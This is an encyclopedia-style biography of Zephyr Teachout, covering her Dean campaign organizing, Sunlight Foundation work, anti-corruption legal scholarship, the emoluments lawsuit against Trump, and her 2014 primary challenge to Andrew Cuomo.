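# Zephyr Teachout: anti-corruption scholar, candidate and anti-monopoly advocate

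## Internet organizing for Howard Dean and work at the Sunlight Foundation, 1999–2008

Zephyr Teachout (born 1971) is an American lawyer and political organizer who teaches at Fordham Law School in New York. She became known as director of internet organizing for Howard Dean, the former Vermont governor who sought the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. She later wrote books about political corruption and monopoly, and ran unsuccessfully for governor of New York, for Congress and for state attorney general.

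Much of Teachout's later work concerns antitrust law, which prohibits cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of monopoly power. Her anti-monopoly position is a broader political view that concentrated private power threatens self-government and that the state should break it up or regulate it, through antitrust law and other means. She twice sought the office of New York attorney general, the state's elected chief legal officer, who can sue companies and enforce antitrust law.

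After college at Yale, Teachout worked on Dean's 1994 campaign for governor, according to *Presidential Marketing*, eWeek's 2003 report on the technology of his presidential campaign. The fullest record of the next years is a 2007 biography from the Berkman Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet. Teachout earned a law degree and a master's in political science at Duke University in 1999, then clerked for Edward Becker, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. In North Carolina, she was a staff attorney at the Center for Death Penalty Litigation. She also co-founded and directed the Fair Trial Initiative in Durham, which offered free legal help to prisoners on death row, according to the local newspaper Indy Week.

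### The Dean campaign

Teachout joined Dean's staff in early 2003 as a deputy field director. The campaign was small, and Dean had predicted that he would come last in fundraising. Thomas Streeter, who later edited a book with her, describes these months in *Web 2.0 and the Dean Campaign 2002-2003*, a set of University of Vermont lecture slides. Strangers were emailing to offer help, and at least one had written twice without an answer. In January 2003 Jerome Armstrong, who ran the political blog MyDD and was acting independently of the campaign, posted a link to Meetup.com, a website where people with a common interest could find one another and arrange to meet. Joe Trippi, Dean's campaign manager, then noticed that about 400 people had registered there for Dean, against roughly 150 each for John Kerry and John Edwards. The number was tiny for a national campaign, but it may have been the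 only measure on which Dean led.

The campaign turned this into a monthly routine, which eWeek described. Headquarters in Vermont set a date and announced it by e-mail, on mailing lists and on the campaign's blog. Supporters registered on Meetup and chose a place nearby. Headquarters used the site's rough headcount to decide how much material to ship. Volunteers then met without staff. At a coffee shop in Greensboro, North Carolina, on November 4, 2003, they received kits with stamps, sample letters and the name and address of an undecided voter in Iowa, whose caucuses would open the nomination contest. They wrote to that voter by hand. By early October, supporters had already mailed more than 40,000 handwritten letters.

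Any supporter who wanted more than a monthly meeting could use Get Local to set up an event, such as a house party or a service project, without approval from headquarters. In late October 2003 the campaign also launched DeanSpace, software for building supporters' websites. Each site could automatically pick up posts from the others, so ideas could spread between groups and staff could see which ones were spreading. Zack Rosen, a volunteer, developed the original model. When Teachout asked on the campaign's blog for programmers to build a tool of this kind, 85 answered almost at once.

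The campaign handed over control both on principle and out of necessity. With an organization in 17 states and no money, Teachout told eWeek, "you give away power as fast as you can." Some of the handover was slow, however. Wolf (2004), in *How the Internet Invented Howard Dean*, found that until October 2003 paid staff still added and removed the meeting coordinators by e-mail and phone, and that some coordinators had made themselves the only channel to headquarters. The campaign then moved to a web system on which supporters could nominate themselves.

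Wolf counted 11 Dean meetings across the country in February 2003. The Dean group then had some 3,000 members, while Meetup's largest group, a club for witches, had 15,000. Teachout kept reloading the page to watch the gap, and the Dean group passed the witches by late March. By early June, 32,353 people had registered, and they could meet at 259 venues in 231 cities, according to The American Prospect. The meetings had by then raised more than $400,000, while Meetup cost the campaign $2,500 a month. In November, 140,500 people were registered. eWeek reported 138,000 volunteers at 820 locations for the November 4 meetings, but that figure is so close to the registration total that it probably counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they came. Online giving also grew. Dean raised $14.8 million in the third quarter of 2003, about half of it online, and by early November the average donation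 was $77.

At the end of October Teachout left headquarters to visit supporters she knew online. Wolf met her at her first stop, a café near the University of California campus in Davis, where students were planning a table at the farmers' market. She and another staffer, Ryan Davis, were traveling in an old Airstream trailer. It broke down in Nevada two days later, and they continued by rental car. Indy Week reported that the full trip was planned to cover 55 cities in 30 states over seven and a half weeks. In Durham on December 11 she spoke to about 25 people in a living room and then to about 65 at a community center. Her rule for online organizing was "Get people in a room together as fast as you can." When one organizer asked what to do in rural counties where only three or four people within 50 miles had signed up, Teachout said organizers should drive out to them so that they would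 not feel alone. She told the radio host Christopher Lydon that by the end she had covered 16,000 miles and slept in 50 strangers' homes. Lydon wrote up the conversation in *The Soul of a New Machine* (2004).

She came back to help run the last push in Iowa, which involved 35,000 handwritten letters and 3,500 visiting volunteers, fewer than the 5,000 Dean had hoped for. He finished third, a result that a New York Times report, quoted by Zachary Roth in the Columbia Journalism Review, called "crushing". By February 2004 he had lost all nine contests held so far and had spent nearly all of the $41 million raised by the end of 2003, but he had a list of more than 600,000 e-mail addresses. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Dean Backers Debate Internet 'Echo Chamber'*, which covered the argument among the campaign's internet advisers over what had gone wrong. Clay Shirky, a technology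 consultant and Dean donor, thought supporters had mistaken their talk among themselves for a sign of much wider interest. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had advised Dean, was stunned by how much the campaign had spent in Iowa and New Hampshire. Many others blamed Dean's missteps, above all his shouted concession speech.

The sign-up figures lend Shirky some support. Of the 32,353 people registered in June 2003, only 363 lived in Iowa and 552 in New Hampshire, so the network had few members in the states that would vote first. Trippi said that people there could see Dean in person several times a month and had little reason to attend a meeting without him. That may be right, but it also means that the network, the campaign's main invention, reached Iowans largely through letters from strangers. Wolf credited the July letters with lifting Dean in the Iowa polls, but the only evidence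 was the timing, and Dean's lead did not last until the caucuses.

Teachout and Streeter edited *Mousepads, Shoe Leather, and Hope*, a 2007 collection of lessons from the campaign. In a passage from the book that appears on its University of Vermont page, Teachout writes that she can imagine the campaign without Get Local and the other tools she worked on, except perhaps Meetup, but not without the participants' shared conviction that they were changing the shape of political society. Her account of what held the effort together is believable, but it does not explain why the effort failed to win votes.

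Teachout was more critical of online politics in *America Offline*, an open letter to the Democratic Party and other groups. The Nation's *Zephyr Teachout to Howard Dean* discussed it in February 2005, just after Dean became the party's chairman. Teachout feared that the internet's energy would go into fundraising and list-building. She wanted the party to use online contacts to found local associations that met regularly in public places, like the lodges and clubs that many Americans belonged to until the 1950s.

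### The payments to bloggers

After Dean's defeat, Teachout worked for America Coming Together, a group that mobilized Democratic voters in 17 swing states, and in 2005 she held a fellowship at the Berkman Center. That January, ahead of a Harvard conference on blogging and journalism, she wrote on her blog about bloggers who took money from the campaigns they covered. Suellentrop (2005) quoted the post at length in *Blogging for Dollars*. Teachout wrote that the Dean campaign had paid Armstrong and Markos Moulitsas, the founder of the popular liberal blog Daily Kos, as consultants "largely in order to ensure that they said positive things about Dean." She added that the two had never committed to supporting Dean in return for the money, but that their support was the campaign's internal goal.

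The conference blog linked to her post, which drew many angry comments, mostly from liberal bloggers (MacKinnon 2005, *Blogging, Journalism & Credibility*). On January 14 the Wall Street Journal covered the dispute. The timing was bad for the two men because the press had just revealed that the Bush administration had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams $240,000 to promote its education policy, and the Journal discussed the two cases together. In the article, excerpted on Daily Kos, Teachout said that the campaign had never explicitly asked for praise but had wanted to keep the men from shifting to a rival. Her larger aim was to get bloggers who also worked as consultants to publish their client lists.

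Both men rejected her account. Moulitsas said that their firm had received $3,000 a month for four months, that he had posted a notice of the work near the top of his site, and that Armstrong had stopped blogging while he ran the campaign's internet advertising. Both had backed Dean long before the contract and continued to back him after it ended. Moulitsas accused Teachout of inventing the charge to advance her cause. Dean's side also denied it. A statement in the comments of the campaign's blog, reprinted by Daily Kos, described the two as technical consultants who had helped choose blogging software and manage advertisements. Trippi and Mathew Gross, the campaign's chief blogger, also disputed her characterization, according to Mother Jones' *Meet the New Bosses* (2007).

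Other journalists mostly sided with the bloggers on the facts. Columbia Journalism Review's *It's a Pig, Anyway You Look at It* (2005) faulted the Journal for leaving the disclosures until the eighth of ten paragraphs. *Armstrong Williams and the blogs* (Grieve, 2005) agreed that the comparison with Williams failed, because Williams had disclosed nothing to his readers, but conceded that the ethics of blogging deserved some thought.

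The record therefore favors the two men on their own conduct, but the campaign's intent is harder to settle. Teachout's and Trippi's accounts conflict, and according to Moulitsas, Trippi did the hiring. Moulitsas also wrote that Armstrong had built the first Dean website in early 2002, more than a year before the contract. If so, Armstrong supported Dean before the campaign paid him, but the campaign may still have paid to keep his support. Moulitsas's notice called the work technical, so if Teachout was right, his readers knew about the payment but not its purpose. Seven Days' *Schooling on Teachout* (2005) noted that an anonymous Vermont political blog brought up the dispute again in July 2005, when people in the state were discussing Teachout as a possible candidate for Congress.

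### The Sunlight Foundation

In her next job, at the Sunlight Foundation, Teachout used the Dean campaign's methods to scrutinize Congress. The Washington nonprofit put information about Congress online and asked the public to help dig through it. Michael Klein, a lawyer and entrepreneur, and Ellen Miller, a veteran campaigner for open government, founded it in January 2006 with $3.5 million from Klein. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Seeking Online Exposure* (2008) traces the name to Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that sunlight is the best disinfectant.

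Teachout was the Sunlight Foundation's first national director, according to a biography from New America, a think tank where she was later a fellow. Her biographies do not date the job, but the foundation's posts give her the title in August 2006. She still held it in February 2007, when Jenkins (2007) interviewed her in *The Culture of Citizenship*. Her Berkman Center biography, which lists her August 2007 book as forthcoming, describes the directorship as a past job.

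In the best-documented of Sunlight's public investigations, volunteers checked which members of the House of Representatives used campaign money to pay their spouses. Federal law barred members from hiring a spouse in their congressional offices, but campaign committees could employ one. Sunlight posted its call for help at 5 p.m. on a Friday in the fall of 2006. Volunteers looked up the name of a member's spouse in the biographies on one public website, searched for it in campaign spending records on another, and submitted their findings online. According to the Sunlight Foundation, they had checked 170 members within seven hours and all 435 by Sunday. About 40 people took part, including a reporter who checked 116 members alone.

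Sunlight's volunteers found 19 House members who had paid their spouses a total of more than $636,000 in that election cycle, according to the foundation's *Citizen Journalists Find Spouses of Incumbents Paid with Campaign Cash* (2006). The largest sum, $78,287 over 18 months, went to the wife of Howard McKeon, a California Republican, who replied that she was paid for the work she did. The volunteers could not test that answer, because spending records show payments but not whether the recipients earned them. Roll Call (2004), a newspaper that covers Congress, had already found at least 15 lawmakers' wives on campaign payrolls. Sunlight's volunteers went further by checking the whole House and publishing a total. After Sunlight and other groups publicized such payments, the House passed a ban on them in July 2007, but the Senate had not voted on it by January 2008.

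In 2006, a bill to create a public database of federal grants and contracts was stalled in the Senate because someone had placed a secret hold on it, a procedural move that blocks a vote. Liberal and conservative blogs and groups including Sunlight asked readers to call their senators and find out who was responsible. The callers narrowed the list to four senators. Ted Stevens, a Republican, then admitted placing a hold, Robert Byrd, a Democrat, made the same admission the next day, and the bill quickly passed. Teachout told WNYC Studios that the senators' offices had not been prepared for constituents' questions about procedure. In the same interview, she described the Punch Clock Campaign, which offered $1,000 to anyone who persuaded a member of Congress to post a daily schedule online. Eight members were posting their schedules by January 2008.

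Volunteers also made mistakes. When 300 of them graded congressional websites, they missed information that was on the sites, and after complaints Sunlight cut the number of sites with failing grades from 499 to 374. Another volunteer highlighted a charity's federal funding, and the charity complained that nobody had reported that it had screened 53,000 people for glaucoma in a year. Bill Allison, who supervised the researchers, said no one had yet fed Sunlight bogus information.

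Teachout valued the work as much for its effect on the volunteers as for what they found. She told Jenkins that politicians liked to give supporters tasks but were wary of giving them roles. She took Wikipedia as proof that small groups of unpaid people could handle dull and important jobs if they felt responsible for them. She did not think the internet by itself would make anyone a citizen. By mid-2007 she had moved to a visiting law teaching post and was writing about what corruption means in the American constitutional tradition.

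## Corruption scholarship at Fordham and the emoluments lawsuit, 2009–2021

The visiting post was at Duke, and Teachout's research became a long article, *The Anti-Corruption Principle* (2009), in the Cornell Law Review. She joined Fordham the same year. Her Fordham Law School faculty page, *Zephyr Teachout*, lists courses in corporations, election law, antitrust and the prosecution of white-collar crime.

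### The anti-corruption principle

Teachout argues in the article that the US Constitution contains a structural commitment against corruption, and that courts should weigh it as they weigh the separation of powers. She starts with the convention that drafted the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. James Madison's notes of the debates contain the word "corruption" 54 times, and the subject came up on almost a quarter of the days. The delegates had in mind the British king, who won over members of Parliament with paid offices, and Samuel Chase, who had lost his place in the Continental Congress after trying to use inside information to profit in the flour market. The long quarrels over offices and salaries that Teachout quotes leave little doubt that the worry was real, though word counts alone are a crude measure of it.

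She argues that the framers understood corruption as the use of public power for private ends, with bribery only one form of it. In this view, an act's purpose made it corrupt, even if the act was lawful. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate, worried that legislators would print paper money to enrich themselves, which they could have done lawfully. She also argues that citizens held a kind of public office, so a contractor who lied to officials to win public money was as corrupt as an official who sold a vote.

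Teachout lists 23 features of the Constitution that she reads as guards against corruption. Most make corruption difficult or unrewarding rather than punish it. Members of Congress may not hold another federal office, or take one that Congress created or whose pay it raised during their term, so they have less to gain from creating offices. The House is large because many people are harder to bribe than a few. Presidential electors vote on the same day in their separate states, so a briber in 1787 would have had to travel bad roads to reach them all. The Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States to accept a present, title, office or emolument (a payment or benefit to an officeholder) from a foreign state unless Congress consents.

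According to a footnote, many of these provisions had other purposes, some more important. This weakens the list, since almost any election rule can be said to hinder corruption.

Teachout's boldest step is to infer a general principle against corruption from the individual clauses. She points out that no clause mentions the separation of powers either, yet courts infer it from how the clauses fit together and what the framers said they were doing, and strike down laws that violate it. The Supreme Court has also inferred that states are immune from lawsuits to which they have not consented, and she thinks the convention's records support that idea far less well than hers. She admits that judges could use this method to bring in almost any opinion of the founding generation. She answers that preventing corruption was a reason for calling the convention, a constant concern during the drafting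 and a selling point for ratification, and that this is true of few other ideas.

The principle would change how judges weigh laws on campaign money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated campaign spending as speech under the First Amendment. It upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because preventing corruption was a strong enough government interest, but struck down limits on spending. Teachout wanted judges to balance free speech and the anti-corruption principle as constitutional principles of equal rank, and to give Congress more room to legislate. As an example, she imagined a law that barred lobbyists from ever running for Congress and made them report their activities every week. A court would start from the framers' fear of corruption, ask how the law affected the motives of officials and lobbyists, and decide whether the danger justified the restriction.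 She did not say how the case should come out. She wrote that the meaning of corruption would evolve, as the meaning of "cruel and unusual punishment" has.

Within months, a May 2009 column in the Lawrence Journal-World, *Author links free speech, corruption*, objected on free-speech grounds, calling Teachout's argument "astonishingly sweeping" and complaining that her idea of corruption took in most of contemporary politics. Her definition is certainly broad. If it covers lawful acts by officials and citizens alike, a legislature can forbid a great deal. In her own historical account, the framers distrusted legislators and put obstacles in their way, yet she asks judges to defer to legislators who write the rules for their own elections, where incumbents have the most to gain.

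### *Citizens United* and the exchange with Tillman

The article reached the Supreme Court within a year. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to distribute it during the 2008 presidential primaries. A 2002 law barred corporations from using their general funds for such broadcasts in the 30 days before a primary. In a separate opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the group could still have paid through its political action committee, a separate fund with millions of dollars. The Hightower Lowdown reprinted the opinion as *Full text of Justice John Paul Stevens*.

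In January 2010 the Court ruled for the group by five votes to four. Teachout wrote in *The Historical Roots of Citizens United v. FEC* (2011) that, under the ruling, Congress could not stop corporations from spending unlimited amounts to elect or defeat candidates. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion recognized only one justification for limiting campaign spending, preventing quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. Quid pro quo corruption is an exchange of money or favors for a specific official act. Kennedy reasoned that money spent independently of a candidate could not be part of such an exchange, and that influence over officials or access to them was not corruption. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Crossroads Chapter 4* (2012), the two sides disagreed on fundamental questions, including whether corporations have the same speech rights as people and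 how far government may go to root out corruption.

Stevens, writing for the four justices in the minority, cited Teachout's article as evidence that the framers were obsessed with corruption and understood it to include officeholders' dependence on private interests. He wrote that the majority had lost sight of that threat. He used her history to broaden the familiar government interest in preventing corruption, but did not adopt her separate constitutional principle.

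Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a concurring opinion that the article's idea of corruption extended to "moral decay" and to citizens who pursue private ends, and he warned that a government able to restrict speech on such grounds could censor anything. The charge about moral decay is unfair, because Teachout mentions it as the broad meaning of corruption and says that her subject is the narrower, political one. His objection about private ends is harder to answer, because she does hold that citizens can corrupt politics by pursuing them in their dealings with government, and many people who petition the government want something for themselves.

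Teachout also criticized Kennedy's reasoning. She told Fordham's news service that if speech deserves protection because listeners benefit from receiving it, the same logic could protect the Syrian government's speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaign spending by most foreign nationals, but it issued no opinion explaining how the ban fits with *Citizens United*.

Seth Barrett Tillman, a law lecturer at Maynooth in Ireland, questioned the scope of her principle in a four-part exchange that began in 2012 in the online edition of the Northwestern University Law Review. He argued that an "office under the United States" meant an appointed position, so the Foreign Emoluments Clause would bind ambassadors and customs collectors but not presidents or members of Congress. George Washington, for example, accepted a portrait of Louis XVI from the French ambassador as president without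 asking Congress. Tillman reasoned that if the framers' rules on gifts and offices mostly concerned appointed officials, a principle drawn from them could hardly justify limits on election spending.

In *Gifts, Offices, and Corruption* (2012), Teachout defended her wider reading. Evidence for it includes Edmund Randolph's statement at Virginia's ratifying convention that a president who took emoluments from foreign powers could be impeached. In *Closing Statement, The Original Public Meaning of the Foreign Emoluments Clause* (2013), Tillman acknowledged some agreement at a very general level but kept his view of the clause. Teachout returned to the subject in *Constitutional Purpose and the Anti-corruption Principle* (2014).

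Neither side has conclusive evidence on the meaning of "office". But even if Tillman is right about foreign gifts, most of Teachout's list is unaffected. The rule against taking newly created offices explicitly names senators and representatives, and Teachout wrote in her 2009 article that the principle does not rest on any one clause.

### *Corruption in America*

The 2009 article jumps from the founding to the modern Supreme Court. *Corruption in America* (Teachout, 2014) covers the two centuries between them, and came out the same year Teachout made corruption a theme of her campaign for governor. In it, she disputes four common beliefs: that corruption law began after Watergate, that it is mainly criminal bribery law, that bribery law is coherent, and that quid pro quo exchange is central to it.

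*Trist v. Child*, a contract case from the 1870s, illustrates her idea well. A lobbyist sued a client who had refused to pay him for getting a claim through Congress. Although nobody had shown that the lobbyist bribed anyone, the Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract because it considered paid lobbying of this kind to be against public policy. The decision left lobbyists with no legal way to collect their fees, though it did not make lobbying a crime.

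The snuff box in the book's subtitle, *From Benjamin Franklin's Snuff Box to Citizens United*, refers to the miniature portrait set with diamonds that Louis XVI gave Franklin when Franklin left his diplomatic post in Paris in 1785. In 2009, Teachout had described the gift as a painting and said that the snuff box belonged to another envoy, Arthur Lee, correcting the legal historian John Noonan, who had called the box Franklin's. Franklin's gift may have been both a portrait and a snuff box, because European kings often gave departing diplomats a jeweled portrait on a gold box.

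Such a present was ordinary politeness at European courts. Nobody had shown that Franklin had betrayed his country, but Americans saw a risk that gratitude might have colored his view of France without his noticing. A prosecutor would have had to prove a bargain, and there probably wasn't one. A rule on gifts avoids the question of motive by barring an official from keeping a present unless Congress agrees. Congress let both men keep their presents.

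In her 2009 article, Teachout suggests that the controversy over these gifts led to the constitutional rule, and she finds the words "of any kind whatever" unusually strict. But the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, had contained the same ban and wording since 1781. The delegates of 1787 added the exception for gifts that Congress approves. The story is therefore weak evidence of growing alarm, though still a good example of how a ban on gifts works.

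Teachout calls such bans bright-line rules and contrasts them with corrupt-intent rules, which require proof of what someone was thinking. The finance blog Naked Capitalism lists some of her examples from the Constitution, including two-year terms for House members, the residency requirement, and minimum ages, which were meant to hinder political dynasties. These rules apply to honest and dishonest people alike. Although Teachout defines corruption by its purpose, she prefers rules that don't require courts to identify one, because motives are hard to see and temptation changes people. She thinks the law should remove the temptation first, and in 2009 she compared the framers' method to keeping casinos out of downtown. The founding debates give her some support. City Ethics, a website on government ethics, quotes her finding that less than half of 1 percent of the references to corruption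 in those debates concerned what people now call bribery.

Teachout uses a modern gift case to show what she thinks courts lost. *Antonin Scalia's bad law, bad history* (Teachout, 2014), an extract from the book, describes presents that Sun-Diamond, a growers' trade association, gave Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy, including tennis tickets worth $2,295, luggage worth $2,427 and $665 in meals. A federal law prohibited gifts made because of an official act. In 1999 Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that prosecutors had to connect the gift to a particular act, so the law didn't cover presents meant to win a regulator's general goodwill. He worried that under a looser reading, a championship team would commit a crime by giving the president a replica jersey. Teachout regards the decision as a forerunner of *Citizens United*.

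A flat ban on gifts does little harm, because officials don't need gifts such as free luggage. A flat ban on campaign spending would also stop people from paying to spread their opinions. In a footnote to her 2009 article, Teachout suggests that Congress might be able to outlaw campaign donations altogether as another kind of gift, though most lawyers would treat the two differently.

Lee Drutman, a political scientist, reviewed the book generously in the magazine Democracy but doubted its central aim. He argued that calling an act corrupt requires knowing what the public good is, and that people disagree about this too deeply for the word to have a settled meaning. In *Quid Pro Con*, Teachout answered that the Supreme Court's narrow definition of corruption threatened the idea of a public good. That may be true, but it does not tell a judge how to recognize corruption. Her earlier comparison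 of corruption to clinical depression, which doctors can discuss sensibly without measuring it directly, is a better reply, but judges need a firmer test before they let a legislature restrict speech.

*On Constructing a Corruption Principle*, a scholarly article, criticizes Teachout on different grounds. It agrees that the Court's current doctrine is wrong, and faults that doctrine for treating political participation as a market good. But it argues, explicitly against Teachout, that nobody can say why an act is corrupt without a political theory. This is probably the more serious criticism. Teachout wants to draw the meaning of corruption from history without committing herself to republicanism, the framers' political philosophy of civic virtue. Yet her central claim, that officials and citizens have a duty to put the public good first in politics, is already a theory of that kind.

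### The suit against President Trump

On January 23, 2017, three days after Donald Trump became president, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued him in federal court in Manhattan under the clause that Teachout and Tillman had debated. Teachout was one of CREW's lawyers, along with the constitutional scholars Laurence Tribe and Erwin Chemerinsky and two former White House ethics lawyers, Norman Eisen and Richard Painter.

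Trump had handed over management of his businesses but kept ownership, so he stood to profit when a foreign government booked rooms at his Washington hotel or a Chinese state-owned bank paid rent at Trump Tower. CREW's lawyers called these payments emoluments and argued that he could not accept them without Congress's consent. They did not have to show that any payment had changed his policies, which was the advantage Teachout saw in bright-line rules. The Justice Department replied that an emolument was payment for service in an office or a similar job, so an ordinary hotel bill did not count. Tillman filed a brief arguing that the clause did not cover the president, but the department did not adopt his position.

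The plaintiffs first had to establish standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. CREW said Trump's conduct had forced it to divert staff and money from other work. In spring 2017 it gained co-plaintiffs with a stronger claim to standing: an association of restaurants and restaurant workers, an owner of hotels and restaurants, and a woman who booked events for hotels. They said they were losing government customers to Trump's properties.

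Judge George Daniels dismissed the case in December 2017. He held that CREW had chosen how to spend its resources, and that customers might prefer Trump's hotels for reasons unrelated to any violation. He also thought that Congress, which has the power to consent to foreign gifts, should deal with the matter. In September 2019 an appeals court panel reversed him 2–1. It held that the hospitality plaintiffs could sue as direct competitors, since an unlawful advantage for Trump's businesses could plausibly draw customers away from them. In 2020 the full appeals court declined to rehear the case.

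The government then took the case to the Supreme Court. On January 25, 2021, five days after Trump left office, the justices vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. No judge in the case had decided what an emolument was. In a parallel suit by Maryland and the District of Columbia, Judge Peter Messitte had accepted the broad definition in 2018 and rejected Tillman's reading, but the Supreme Court ended that case the same way that day. A bright-line rule spares plaintiffs from proving a bargain, but it does not settle who may sue to enforce it, and the four years of litigation were mostly about that question.

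### The Supreme Court's law in 2026

The Court has continued to narrow what counts as corruption. In criminal law, it overturned the conviction of former Virginia governor Bob McDonnell in 2016, although he had accepted valuable gifts and loans from a businessman. It held that merely arranging a meeting was not an official act. *Corruption Law After McDonnell* (Gilchrist 2016) nevertheless described this branch of law as "not dead yet". In 2024 the Court held that a major federal bribery law for state and local officials did not cover rewards given after an official act without an earlier agreement.

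Its rulings on campaign money have followed the same course. The Court ended Arizona's system of extra public money for candidates whose opponents outspent them, and in 2014, in *McCutcheon v. FEC*, it struck down the limit on an individual's total donations in national elections. The justices split along ideological lines each time, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). In 2022 the Court struck down a limit on how much a campaign could use from post-election donations to repay its candidate's loans. A spokesman for Senator Ted Cruz, who brought the case, said the limit had favored incumbents and the very rich, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Sen. Ted Cruz in campaign finance case* (2022). If that is right, the limit is an awkward example for Teachout, because Congress had protected its own members in the name of fighting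 corruption.

The latest ruling came on June 30, 2026, in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). It concerned limits on what a party can spend in consultation with its candidate, for example on a television advertisement. For a national party committee in a Senate race, the limit ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800, depending on the state. The limits were meant to stop donors from evading the cap on gifts to candidates by sending the money through a party. A lower court had upheld them in 2024 because a 2001 Supreme Court precedent required it to, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The Trump administration declined to defend the limits.

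The justices voted six to three to strike down the limits and overrule the 2001 decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress may restrict campaign money only to target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, not influence, access or gratitude. He considered the other protections sufficient. These were the caps on contributions to candidates, the rule that money a donor directs to a candidate through a party counts as a contribution to that candidate, and public disclosure. He also noted that most states let parties coordinate spending with their candidates with few limits, and that no evidence of corruption had emerged there. But the Court was looking for exchanges of money for official acts, which would not reveal the kind of gratitude that worried Americans about Franklin's gift.

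The majority had a stronger practical argument. Political action committees raised more than $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, while the parties raised $2.7 billion, so the limits put parties at a disadvantage against outside groups that could spend without limit. Some supporters of campaign finance rules had wanted to end the limits for that reason. The decision does not change the caps on individuals' gifts to candidates and parties, or the rules for corporate political action committees, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

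Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with the $7,000 the donor could give the candidate directly. In 2010 Stevens had used Teachout's history to argue for a wider meaning of corruption. Kagan defended the limits as a way to prevent quid pro quo deals, and disagreed with the majority about how much regulation that takes.

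## Campaigns for governor, Congress and attorney general, 2014–2021

### The 2014 race for governor

New York allows fusion voting, which lets several parties nominate the same candidate. The candidate appears on each party's ballot line, and the votes from all the lines count toward one total. A small party can give an extra line to a Democrat or Republican it likes, or threaten to split the vote by running its own candidate. Teachout entered electoral politics when a small party made such a threat.

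The Working Families Party, a left-wing party with strong ties to labor unions, usually nominated the Democratic candidate. In 2014 many of its members were reluctant to back Governor Andrew Cuomo, whom they considered too conservative on taxes and spending. An April poll by the Siena Research Institute put Cuomo at 39%, with the Republican Rob Astorino and an unnamed Working Families candidate at 24% each. Teachout sought the party's nomination at its convention on May 31 but lost to Cuomo, 59% to 41%, after he promised to support the party's agenda, including a Democratic takeover of the State Senate. Teachout's supporters doubted he would keep his word. Republicans won an outright majority in the Senate that November.

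Teachout then entered the Democratic primary with Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had coined the term "net neutrality", as her candidate for lieutenant governor. They wanted to reverse Cuomo's tax cuts for the wealthy, spend more on schools, transportation and broadband, end high-stakes testing, and pay for election campaigns with public money. They also promised to ban fracking. Corruption, a natural theme for Teachout, was topical because Cuomo had shut down the Moreland Commission, a panel he had set up to investigate corruption in state politics, and a federal prosecutor was looking into his interference with its work.

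Two Cuomo campaign interns went to court to remove Teachout from the ballot. The state constitution requires a governor to have lived in New York for the five years before the election, and Teachout had held a Vermont driver's license until that spring, according to the Brooklyn Eagle. She said she had lived in New York since joining Fordham in 2009. A trial judge rejected the challenge, and four judges of the Appellate Division, Second Department, agreed on August 20 in *Matter of Weiss v Teachout* (2014). Election law defines residence as a permanent home to which a person always intends to return, and the challengers had to disprove Teachout's residency by clear and convincing evidence. The judges accepted that she had moved several times within the city and kept close ties to Vermont, but called this "nothing more than an ambiguity", which did not meet that standard.

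Cuomo refused to debate Teachout and avoided saying her name until the final days, according to the Associated Press' *Cuomo defeats Teachout* (2014). His running mate, Kathy Hochul, looked more vulnerable because she had a conservative record for a New York Democrat. Primary voters chose the two offices separately, so Wu could win even if Teachout lost. The New York Times endorsed Wu but neither candidate for governor. Its editorial board praised Teachout but thought her too inexperienced, and was less concerned about Wu's inexperience because a lieutenant governor has fewer duties, according to Dorf on Law's *Defining Corruption (Or How Tim Wu Could Become Governor of New York)* (2014). Party leaders rallied to Hochul in the last weeks. She beat Wu with 60.2% of the vote and became governor when Cuomo resigned in 2021.

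Cuomo far outspent Teachout. He had spent almost $20 million since 2011, about $14 million of it in the past year, and still had $30.5 million in the bank. Teachout had raised about $600,000 and spent $283,000. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis reposted by the blog Democracy Gone Astray (2014). The analysis put spending per vote at $60.62 for Cuomo and $1.57 for Teachout. Eric Petry of the Brennan Center, a law institute, used a figure of $42.64 for Cuomo, which counts only his last year of spending. Petry also noted that Teachout relied heavily on donations of $100 or less in the final weeks.

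The comparison overstates how much less Teachout spent per vote than Cuomo, because her total only covers spending up to 11 days before the vote and some of his money was meant for the general election. But her campaign eventually raised about $800,000, and even if she spent all of it, she paid only about $4 per vote. She never ran a statewide advertisement, according to *Cuomo's primary win showed weaknesses* (Spector, 2014).

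On September 9 Cuomo won with 361,380 votes (62.9%) to Teachout's 192,210 (33.5%), and the comedian Randy Credico took the rest, according to the state election board's figures in Ballotpedia's *New York gubernatorial and lieutenant gubernatorial election, 2014*. A poll taken days earlier had put Teachout at 26%, with 16% undecided. Among those who had chosen between her and Cuomo, she already had 31%, so most of her apparent late surge disappears when undecided voters are excluded.

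Teachout carried about 30 of the state's 62 counties, nearly all upstate. She won nearly 70% in Ulster County, 66% in Sullivan and 57% in Dutchess, according to WAMC, a public radio station in Albany. The county map exaggerates her strength, because only about 6,400 people voted in Ulster and 5,400 in Dutchess, while Cuomo won the most populous counties. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Didn’t Teachout Win the New York Gubernatorial Primary?* (2014) called his victory a landslide, though a smaller one than expected.

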